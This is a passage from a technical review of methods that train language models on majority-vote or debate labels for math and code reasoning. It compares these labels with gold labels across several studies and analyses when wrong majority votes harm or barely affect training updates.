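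Samanta and colleagues tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, training on 1,500 problems per dataset and testing on 500. They report that debate labels gave results comparable to gold labels on GSM8K and MATH with four training methods, including DPO and GRPO, but some of the differences were sizeable. When they trained Llama-8B with GRPO and let three copies debate the test problems, gold labels gave 48.6% on MATH and debate labels gave 44.8%. On GSM8K, debate labels were a point ahead. With 500 test problems, either difference could be due to chance. In one place, they state that debate labels outperform gold labels, which is a stronger claim than their own description of the results.

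The experiment limited responses to 256 tokens, which makes it a weak test of label quality. A model can gain a lot under this limit by learning to finish in time, which both types of label reward. With Qwen-2B on GSM8K, the share of responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6% after training. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted without the limit and attribute most of them to better reasoning.

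They also compared debate labels with ordinary votes, using DPO without ScPO's weights. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the accuracy of a single response, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | MATH, ordinary vote | MATH, debate | GSM8K, ordinary vote | GSM8K, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 2.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
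| Phi-4B | 0.1 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama-8B | 3.7 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 18.2 |

Debate did better than the ordinary vote in all eight comparisons, but the ordinary vote used only the three first-round answers, which often contain no majority. With the untrained Qwen-2B on GSM8K, all three answers differed or the vote had no usable winner in a large share of cases. A vote over eight samples, as in ScPO, would have been more informative. The debate-trained models also saw the other copies' solutions in their training prompts, so the labels were not the only difference. In a GSM8K test with three of the models, those added solutions accounted for one to two points of single-response accuracy.

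### Voted answers and voted program tests

Many studies of voted labels do not compare them with gold labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares DPO on voted labels with other label-free methods only. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also has no gold baseline for mathematics, but it compares votes with labels from a much stronger model. For programming, it compares votes with real tests.

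The method treats every label as a test that a solution must pass. A mathematics problem has one test, that the final answer matches the label. A programming problem has several tests, each with an input and the expected output. This extends voting to programs, which have no final answer to count.

A language model first writes test inputs for the problem. The model in training then writes several programs, and the researchers run each program on each input. The most frequent output for each input becomes the test's expected output. For example, if seven of ten programs print 12 for some input, the expected output is 12.

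Each program's score is the share of tests it passes. In the programming experiments, a chosen program had to pass at least half of the tests and beat the rejected program's score by 0.4 or 0.6. The method does not require a perfect score because some voted outputs are wrong, and a correct program fails the tests that use them.

#### Mathematics

Jiao and colleagues first trained Mathstral-7B to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to 500,000 problems. They then ran one round of preference training on the same problems, using GPT-4o's answers as labels. After that, they ran up to three rounds on 300,000 other problems, using voted labels. Neither set had human-checked answers to serve as gold labels, because GPT-4o had helped to write both.

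| Stage | MATH | GSM8K | College Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 58.3 | 85.6 | 34.3 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's solutions | 61.4 | 87.3 | 38.4 |
| Preference training, GPT-4o labels | 66.7 | 90.0 | 41.3 |
| Voted labels, round 1 | 67.8 | 90.8 | 42.0 |
| Voted labels, round 2 | 68.6 | 90.3 | 42.2 |
| Voted labels, round 3 | 68.2 | 90.4 | 42.3 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise in MATH accuracy from 58.3% to 68.6%. GPT-4o's solutions and labels account for 8.4 of those 10.3 points, and voting accounts for the remaining 1.9. Voting contributed a larger share of the gain with the base version of Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-4o's labels raised that model's MATH accuracy from 53.8% to 55.0%, and five rounds of voted labels, each on new problems, then raised it to 57.8%.

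Jiao and colleagues also used more detailed pairs than ScPO did. They cut solutions off partway, had the model complete each fragment three times, scored the fragment by how often the completions reached the labelled answer, and built preference pairs from the fragments. With GPT-4o's labels, Mathstral scored 66.7% on MATH when trained on these pairs and 63.0% when trained on pairs of whole solutions.

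Reversing the order of the labels gives a more direct comparison. When voted labels came first, one round of preference training took Mathstral from 61.4% to 64.6% on MATH. One round with GPT-4o's labels took it to 66.7%, so voting produced about 60% as much improvement. The two runs used different problems, which Jiao and colleagues assume were about equally difficult.

The order of the labels also affected the final result. Using GPT-4o's labels first and voted labels second gave 67.8%, while the reverse order gave 65.2%. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the better labels should come first. A plausible reason is that early gains in the model's accuracy also improve the labels it later produces by voting.

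Voted training also helped on hard test problems. Jiao and colleagues selected 1,580 MATH problems on which the imitation-trained model's majority answer was wrong. Greedy accuracy on this subset was 23.6% after preference training with GPT-4o's labels and 26.7% after two rounds of training with voted labels. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have learned something useful from others on which its votes were more reliable.

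#### Programming

For programming, Jiao and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B and problems from APPS, a dataset that comes with real tests. They first trained the model on GPT-4o programs that had passed those tests, so the experiment still relied on gold labels. They then compared preference training using the real tests with preference training using voted tests on the same problems. The scores are the percentage of problems solved on the APPS test set and on LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark.

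| Tests used to build the pairs | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Real tests | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Voted tests | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Voted tests, no more per problem than real ones | 14.8 | 21.1 |

Voted tests did slightly better than real ones, but there were about twice as many of them, with an average of 10.0 voted tests and 5.2 real tests per APPS training problem. A short list of tests can miss special cases and let a faulty program pass. Real tests were clearly better when the numbers were equal. When Jiao and colleagues removed voted tests to match the number of real ones, both scores fell below their level before preference training.

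The researchers also checked the voted tests against a correct program for each problem. In the first round, 62.7% of the expected outputs were right. Tests built from GPT-4o's programs were right 82.4% of the time and led to a higher first-round score on APPS, 17.9%. But after two more rounds using voted tests on additional problems, both versions reached 19.1%. Starting with weaker labels caused no lasting disadvantage in programming, although it did in mathematics.

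### Training a visual judge on voted pairs

The largest reported advantage for votes over gold labels comes from Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*. They trained judges, which are models that compare two answers to a question about an image. Judges trained on voted pairs outperformed those trained on pairs built from correct answers by 8.6% on the reasoning part of one benchmark and 9.5% on the visual question-answering part of another.

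The starting model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, sampled 16 responses to each question with a short answer. If at least five agreed, the most frequent answer became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen different answer became the worse one. In the gold version, the dataset's correct answer determined which response was preferred.

The judge then compared the two answers and explained its verdict. Lin and colleagues kept an explanation only if the judge chose the preferred answer whichever answer came first, and fine-tuned the judge to imitate these explanations. They repeated the process for four rounds. They never trained the judge with DPO on the answers themselves, and the benchmarks measured its skill at judging answers rather than solving problems, so the result offers little direct evidence about pairs for training a solver.

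Part of the advantage came from having more data, since more voted examples than gold ones passed the filter in each round. When Lin and colleagues cut the voted set to the size of the gold set, the judge trained on it did worse than before, but still better than the judge trained on the gold set.

The filter may explain both the larger training set and some of the remaining difference. The same model supplies the answers and the first verdicts, so it probably tends to favor its own majority answer. When that answer is wrong, the judge would usually reject the correct answer in a gold-labelled pair, and the filter would then discard the pair. Filtering therefore removes many of the gold-labelled pairs that would correct the model. DPO keeps such pairs and gives them more weight.

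Lin and colleagues suggest another reason: a judge can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. In their example, two responses transcribe a number from an image, and one adds a digit. The judge chooses the correct transcription because it comes with more description, without noticing the extra digit in the other. They present this only as an illustration. The same thing can happen with a voted pair, so it does not explain why votes would work better.

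The size of the advantage is also hard to interpret. On the reasoning benchmark, the voted judge improved from 0.549 to 0.596 over four rounds, a relative gain of 8.6%, which is also its reported lead over the judge trained on gold labels. If that lead is also relative and refers to the final round, training on gold labels barely improved the judge on this benchmark, even though Lin and colleagues write that it did help.

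## When the most frequent answer is wrong

Taking more samples makes a vote more stable, but it makes the voted label more accurate only when the correct answer is the model's most probable one. In a 2026 study of DPO on voted labels, Wang and colleagues separate two kinds of error. In population-majority bias, the model's most probable answer is wrong, so the vote would be wrong even with unlimited samples. In finite-rollout variation, a limited set of samples happens to miss the model's most probable answer. (A rollout is one sampled solution.)

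### How the two errors combine

The analysis assumes that each problem has only two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Let $V_m$ be the probability that a vote over $m$ samples misses the most probable answer. The probability that the voted label is wrong is then

$$
U_m = (1-B)\,V_m + B\,(1-V_m).
$$

When the vote picks the model's most probable answer, the label is correct if and only if that answer is correct, so if the most probable answer is wrong, the label can be correct only when the vote picks a different one.

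Let $p$ be the probability that a single sampled solution is correct. Wang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent samples strays from its expected value, to show that

$$
V_m \le \exp\!\big(-2m\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big).
$$

The limit shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. The table compares it with exact probabilities for a model that is right 60% of the time on one problem and 40% of the time on another. $V_m$ is the same for both problems.

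| Votes | Label correct, $p$ = 60% | Label correct, $p$ = 40% | Exact $V_m$ | Upper limit on $V_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 98% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 27% | 84% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 15% | 61% |
| 65 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 27% |

Taking 65 votes almost always gives the correct label on the first problem but the wrong one on the second, where a single sample is more likely to be correct. The exponential bound is loose here, since it requires 150 votes to guarantee the accuracy that 65 achieve.

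Let $\alpha$ be the share of problems on which the most probable answer is wrong. If $p$ is at least $\gamma$ away from 50% on every problem, the average error rate of the labels differs from $\alpha$ by at most $\exp(-2m\gamma^2)$. This bound is weak in practice because a single problem with $p$ near 50% makes $\gamma$ tiny. The error rate still approaches $\alpha$ as the number of votes grows, as long as $p$ is not exactly 50% on any problem.

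Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the trained model's DPO loss on correctly labelled pairs. Training on more pairs reduces one term in this limit and taking more votes reduces another, but neither reduces $\alpha$. This does not prove that training fails when $\alpha$ is large, because the actual loss may be well below the limit and wrong labels on different problems can partly cancel out.

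Assuming only two possible answers also makes wrong votes look more harmful than they usually are. Under that assumption, every wrong vote produces a pair that ranks the wrong answer above the correct one, when in practice both answers in the pair may be wrong.

### When there are many possible answers

When a problem has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread out. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 256 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each MATH-500 problem. The vote was right on 45% of the problems, but more than half of the solutions were right on only 20%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where it would have failed under the two-answer model.

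What matters in this case is the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival. If that lead is $\Delta$ and there are $K$ possible answers, the probability of a wrong vote is at most $(K-1)\exp(-m\Delta^2/2)$, as *Label-free steering* (2026) shows. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a tighter limit:

$$
P(\text{wrong vote}) \le (K-1)\,e^{-ms}, \qquad s = -\log\!\big(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\big),
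$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the correct answer and $p_2$ that of the closest rival. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each. With 64 samples, the first limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, while the second puts the chance of a wrong vote at 21% or less. Li and Long also prove the converse. If a wrong answer had the 30% and the correct answer only 10%, the vote would be right at most 3% of the time.

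According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 64 samples can be enough to identify the most common answer even when the model gives it as little as about 6% of the time, assuming the other answers are much rarer.

Very large samples can be used to estimate $\alpha$ because they leave almost no variation from the finite number of rollouts. Bay and Yearick analysed released logs with 10,000 solutions per GSM8K problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer at least once on essentially every problem, but its most frequent answer was right on only 87% of them, compared with 97% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Drawing more samples would therefore still leave about 13% of the smaller model's labels and 3% of the larger model's wrong. On MATH-500, the 1-billion-parameter model's voted accuracy levelled off after about 64 samples, although the correct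 answer appeared among the 256 samples for 88% of problems.

Stronger models also have many wrong majorities on MATH-500. When Li and Long took nine solutions per problem, a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems with gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but was outvoted on 6.6% of all problems. On about three quarters of the problems where a wrong answer won, the correct answer never appeared, so a voted pair from those nine solutions could only have compared two wrong answers.

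### Why votes cannot reveal a wrong majority

Suppose that on each of two problems, 60% of a model's solutions end in one answer and 40% in another, but the majority answer is correct on the first problem and wrong on the second. Any rule that uses only vote counts must treat the two problems alike. Drawing more samples would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. This is why Wang and colleagues conclude that population-majority bias is generally impossible to identify without outside information.

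A high vote share is still useful evidence if wrong answers rarely agree. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that if the most common wrong answer never accounts for more than $1/L$ of all wrong solutions, any answer with a true share above $1/L$ must be correct. For example, if wrong solutions always split evenly between two answers, $L$ is 2 and a share above 50% is enough. No share is high enough when all wrong solutions share one mistake, because $L$ is then 1.

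Measuring $L$ requires gold labels, though they can come from a different set of similar problems. Khanbayov and Kurban measured it for three models that answer questions about charts. On questions where the most frequent answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to a threshold of 67% to 75%. Because these are medians, many questions would need a higher threshold. In small samples, the winner of a vote is partly a matter of luck, so its observed share overstates its true share on average. Mathematics answers may be more spread out than answers about charts, so these thresholds don't apply directly to mathematics.

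Running code can supply some of the missing information. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets extra votes. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with these votes scored 20.8% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 15.8% when trained with ordinary votes. On MATH-500, it scored 74.6% compared with 73.0%. The program follows the solution's reasoning, so it should be better at catching arithmetic slips than at catching misreadings of the question.

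*Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to correct wrong majorities without any outside check. It trains a copy of the model to unlearn its most frequent answer, takes a second vote with that copy, and favours answers that do well in both votes. The proof assumes that unlearning suppresses a wrong leading answer but preserves the correct one. The method depends on this assumption to distinguish wrong majorities from correct ones, and the votes cannot be used to confirm it.

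### Smaller updates for weak votes

Wang and colleagues propose prompt-conditional distributionally robust DPO (PC-Dr.DPO) to limit the harm from finite-rollout variation. The method treats a low vote share as a sign that a new set of samples might produce a different label. It does not address population-majority bias.

PC-Dr.DPO builds on Dr.DPO, an earlier loss that gives less weight to pairs whose label conflicts with the model's current ranking, since such labels may be wrong. Ordinary DPO gives those pairs the most weight. PC-Dr.DPO applies the reweighting separately to each problem and makes it stronger when the vote is weak.

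In each round, the model writes 32 solutions per problem and the method forms eight pairs from them. Let $q_i$ be the value of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss for pair $i$, which is the model's current probability that the chosen response is better. If the most frequent answer has a vote share of $v$, the weight of the pair is

$$
w_i = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k q_k^{1/T}}, \qquad T = 2v.
$$

A weak vote lowers $T$ and shifts weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the labelled order. DPO makes only small updates on such pairs, so the total update for the problem shrinks.

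The effect can be small. For example, two pairs with $q$ values of 60% and 40% have weights of 57% and 43% when the vote share is 75%, and 69% and 31% when it is 25%. If the two pairs would otherwise affect the model equally, the total update is only about 5% smaller at the 25% vote share.

At the start of a round, the vote share has no effect. The reference is the model that wrote the solutions, so every $q_i$ is 50% and every pair has the same weight. The weights differ only after the first updates have moved the model away from its reference. ScPO's weights, by contrast, reduce the influence of a weak vote from the first update. The pairs for a problem also share one voted label, so if that label is wrong, no pair has the right one and reweighting can only weaken the update.

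From the second round on, PC-Dr.DPO also replaces plain counting with scores. It scores each solution by how much the previous round of training raised its log-probability, and the label is the answer whose solutions have the highest total score. The theory above concerns plain votes, so it does not fully describe this version.

A cache is meant to stop the model from forgetting what it has learned. When all 32 solutions to a problem agree, they can't form a pair, and the method saves them in the cache. If a later vote on the same problem gives a different answer, the method discards the new pairs and trains the model to imitate the saved solutions. This would preserve a wrong unanimous answer just as well as a correct one.

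### Results on six benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's problems without the answers, then measured its accuracy on the same problems. Their main baseline was test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a 2025 method that rewards solutions for matching the most frequent answer. The table gives average percent accuracy over 32 sampled solutions per problem. AMC is a set of 83 high-school competition problems.

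| Model | AMC, before | AMC, TTRL | AMC, PC-Dr.DPO | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, TTRL | MATH-500, PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22.0 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.1 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.8 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
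| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.5 | 29.9 | 34.6 | 40.3 | 57.4 | 58.4 |

Across six benchmarks and five models, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three baselines in 24 of 30 settings. It won outright in 18 and tied in four, and in the other two every method collapsed. Most of the gain over the untrained models came simply from training on voted labels, since TTRL achieved nearly as much. The results include no error bars, and many of the leads are below one point.

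PC-Dr.DPO had its largest leads on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, where the baselines often made the model worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score rose from 39.5% to 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO but fell to 10.9% with TTRL. Wang and colleagues scored each model's final checkpoint rather than its best one, which keeps gold labels out of the selection and favors stable training.

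PC-Dr.DPO never beat the best baseline on AIME 2025, the benchmark where the untrained models did worst. That fits the theory, because a method that only addresses finite-rollout variation can't help when the most probable answer is wrong. Nearly all the labels for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 were wrong, and the model's accuracy fell to zero as its vote shares approached 100%.

The ablations covered only a few settings. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fixing $T$ at 2 lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. Choosing labels by plain vote count instead of by score gave 44.6% and 71.4%, about the same as TTRL. The advantage over TTRL with this model therefore seems to depend on both the label selection and the reweighting. Removing the cache lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

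### Giving no positive label

When the vote is weak, a method can also avoid naming a correct answer. ScPO does this with a threshold that drops the problem. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the problem and has the model learn from answers that are probably wrong. Its method, selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL), uses GRPO instead of DPO.

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the vote shares of the two most frequent answers. The most frequent answer gets a positive label only if

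$$
v_1 \ge 0.375 \quad \text{and} \quad v_1 - v_2 > 0.125.
$$

An answer gets a negative label if its vote share is below 0.125 and the solutions that led to it had average or higher entropy. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty and is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. All other answers stay unlabelled. The reward for a positive label grows with the vote share, and the penalty for a negative label is largest for the rarest answers. A small extra term favours answers with low entropy.

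The entropy test is meant to protect rare correct answers. For Qwen2.5-3B's first solutions on AIME 2024, average entropy was 0.208 when the solution was correct and 0.288 when it was wrong. On MATH-500 the averages were much closer, at 0.245 and 0.272.

Weak votes are a particular concern with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the solutions match the voted label, each of them gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. The advantage is 1 when half the solutions match and 3 when only a tenth do. The combined advantage of the matching solutions is still smaller in the second case because there are fewer of them.

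Consider 32 solutions, of which ten end in 12, eight end in 15 and the other 14 are spread evenly over seven answers. The leading answer has only 31% of the votes, so it gets no positive label. Suppose that the seven rare answers all pass the entropy test and so get negative labels. Leaving out the small entropy term in the reward, the advantages are:

| Final answer | Solutions | Ordinary vote | SCRL |
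|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | +1.48 | +0.88 |
| 15 | 8 | −0.67 | +0.88 |
| Seven rare answers | 2 each | −0.67 | −1.13 |

An ordinary vote would push the model towards 12 and away from 15. SCRL treats the two alike, which keeps 15 available if it is the correct answer. But SCRL abstains only partially. Penalising the rare answers lowers the average reward, so solutions ending in 12 are still reinforced even though they have no positive label.

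The rule also can't filter out a wrong answer that gets most of the votes. In the earlier example with five votes for 12, two for 15 and one for 9, the answer 12 easily meets both conditions, whether or not it is correct.

### Results with abstention

Yan and colleagues also trained on the test problems without using the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent when 32 solutions per problem were used for labelling and 16 of those for training. Minerva is a set of physics-based problems that need calculation.

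| Test set | Qwen2.5-3B, before | TTRL | SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | TTRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 16.8 | 26.9 |
| AMC | 23.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 34.0 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| MATH-500 | 50.0 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 46.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Minerva | 21.4 | 31.6 | 29.5 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 41.6 |

SCRL helped most on AIME 2025, where votes are weakest, and made little difference on AMC and MATH-500. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's gain over TTRL is fewer than two problems. With 64 solutions for labelling, SCRL's lead on AIME 2025 was 3.8 points for both models. Its 27-point lead on Minerva arose because TTRL became unstable, and the 14.5% reported for TTRL is its best score before it got worse.

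The improvement also carried over to problems outside the training set. After training only on AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.1% on MATH-500 with SCRL and 58.5% with TTRL.

Negative labels seem to matter more than abstention. Without negative labels, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.2% on AIME 2025, slightly below its starting point, and 37.7% on AMC. With negative labels but no abstention, so that the most frequent answer always got a positive label, it scored 3.9% and 41.8%. The negative labels were almost always right on AMC, which is plausible because a rare answer is usually wrong even when the most frequent one is too.

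Abstaining too often can also limit a model's gains. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B did worse with SCRL than with TTRL. Yan and colleagues think the model lacked the necessary physics knowledge and gave widely scattered answers. Rounding and different ways of writing the same result split the correct votes further, so few answers qualified for a positive label. SCRL used the same thresholds in every experiment, but they were the best of four combinations tested on AIME 2025, so gold labels may have influenced the choice.

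In *TTPO*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable negative labels are when the vote is wrong. During training of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026, the voted label was wrong on about 85% of problems. On those problems, about 79% of the solutions that disagreed with it were also wrong. Their method therefore penalises disagreeing solutions. On agreeing solutions, it trains the model to match the token probabilities of a copy that has been shown the voted answer. Average accuracy on three competitions rose from 38.0% to 45.2%, compared with 40.2% for TTRL. These are the best scores during training, so gold labels helped select them.

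Despite the 79% figure, penalising every solution that disagrees with a wrong voted label can still shift the model towards the wrong majority, because about 21% of those solutions are correct, while all the solutions that agree with the label are wrong. SCRL reduces this risk by penalising only answers that are both rare and uncertain.

When the vote is weak, a model can also check the candidates itself. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) has the model judge the most frequent answers and uses the best one that passes as the label. If none passes, the generator does not train on that problem. At low vote shares, this made the labels up to about five percentage points more accurate than voting alone, but the benefit was near zero at medium shares and vanished at high ones. The judge cannot overrule a strong vote, so a wrong answer with a large majority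 still becomes the label.

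## Why wrong votes often do little harm in a large batch

Training on votes often brings most of the improvement that gold labels bring, even though a vote cannot add information about a single problem. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected results from earlier reinforcement learning studies. Rewards based on votes achieved 98% of the gold-label gain with Qwen2.5-3B and 69% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500. In four experiments from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the share ranged from roughly 55% to 100%.

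Voted accuracy can also rise, which is harder to explain. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's voted accuracy on MATH-500, with 64 samples per problem, from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only taught the model to give its original majority answers more often, this figure would have stayed near 66.4%.

Wrong votes often do little harm partly because a wrong label can still give most solutions the correct reward. On AIME 2024, *TTRL* (2025) reports that only 37% of voted labels were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong solutions tend to have different answers, so most of them don't match the wrong label and correctly get no reward. The 92% overstates the quality of the signal, though, because when every solution to a problem is wrong, gold labels lead to no update, while the vote still rewards the most common mistake.

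Wilson and colleagues add that all problems update the same model parameters, so wrong labels matter only if their errors on different problems push those parameters in the same direction.

### Many problems, one update

Wilson and colleagues studied GRPO, which makes a single change to the model for a whole batch of problems. If $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of response $j$ to problem $i$ (its reward minus the average for that problem), the contribution of problem $i$ and the total update are

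$$
g_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i), \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i.
$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of a response fastest, and $B$ is the number of problems in the batch. When the majority answer is correct, votes and gold labels give the same $g_i$, so the updates $G_{\text{vote}}$ and $G_{\text{gold}}$ differ only because of problems where the majority is wrong.

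In a large batch, a wrong label has little effect even on its own problem, because most of the change in the model's output on that problem comes from the other problems' gradients. In a test of eight problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for at most 0.38% of the change in its output on two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64 problems.

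The other problems in a batch can also push the model towards the right answer on a problem where the vote was wrong. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues examined 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong. They estimate that the update based on voted labels still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Nearly all of this push came from the other problems, and it was about as strong as it would have been with gold labels.

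### Shrinkage and misdirection

The voted update can differ from the gold update in length and in direction. Wilson and colleagues separate the two:

$$
G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp, \qquad R = \frac{\lVert E_\perp \rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{gold}} \rVert}.
$$

$\lambda$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the update based on votes. $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, the part at right angles to the gold update, and $R$ is its relative size. Only misdirection changes the update's direction. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, and optimizers with adaptive step sizes largely compensate for it.

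If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the problems have a wrong voted label, then

$$
R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.
$$

Here $s_g$ is the typical size of a problem's gold gradient, and $s_e$ is the typical size of the misdirecting error on a mislabelled problem. The average alignment between problems is $\rho_g$ for the gold gradients and $\rho_e$ for the errors. An alignment of 0 means the gradients or errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

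The formula follows from how vectors add. Unrelated vectors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, as in a random walk, while the sum of vectors that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to their number. Gold gradients share a direction because similar changes help on many problems. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), the gold signal outgrows them and $R$ shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. If the errors also share a direction, $R$ never falls below roughly $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, however large the batch.

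For example, suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally large, $\rho_g$ is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage. The table gives the angle between the voted and gold updates.

| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors | Errors as aligned as the gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29° | 30° |
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 1,024 | 8° | 22° |

With 16 problems, it hardly matters whether the errors are related. With 1,024, it matters a great deal.

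Wilson and colleagues correctly write that the misdirection $R$ vanishes however often the labels are wrong, provided the errors are unrelated. But a small $R$ doesn't guarantee the right direction. If the labels carried no gold signal, $\lambda$ would be 1 and only the misdirection would remain.

In the simplest case, errors are random. If each gold reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$. The constant $\varepsilon$ disappears when GRPO subtracts the average reward, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. Flipping 20% of the rewards therefore leaves an expected update 60% as large, in the same direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, gives a more general formula, in which the remaining fraction is one minus the false-positive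 rate minus the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers.

### Votes and gold labels on five models

To test this account, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled response. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

They compared directions by the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold updates do not have a cosine of 1 when they come from different problems. The researchers therefore split the problems into halves and measured three cosines between one half and the other: $X$ for votes against gold, $Y$ for gold against gold and $Z$ for votes against votes. The corrected cosine

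$$
c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}
$$

estimates how closely the two updates would agree if the batch were so large that the choice of problems no longer mattered. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold with gold | Votes with gold | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
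| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

The corrected cosine is about 1 for every model. The intervals still allow for real differences, since a cosine of 0.988 is an angle of 9 degrees and 0.921 is 23 degrees. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, votes agreed with gold clearly less than gold agreed with itself. The corrected value still reaches 1 because the voted updates were also noisier, and that noise matters in a batch of limited size.

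The errors from voting looked unrelated across problems. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors on problems with a wrong majority had an average cosine of 0.0002 with each other, no higher than for a random reward. The gold gradients had an average cosine of 0.007 on those problems and 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. Wilson and colleagues also estimated the batch size at which the shared part of the gold gradients outweighs the part specific to each problem. It was 37 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, 43 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 66 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A second method gave about 50 for Qwen3-4B-Base.

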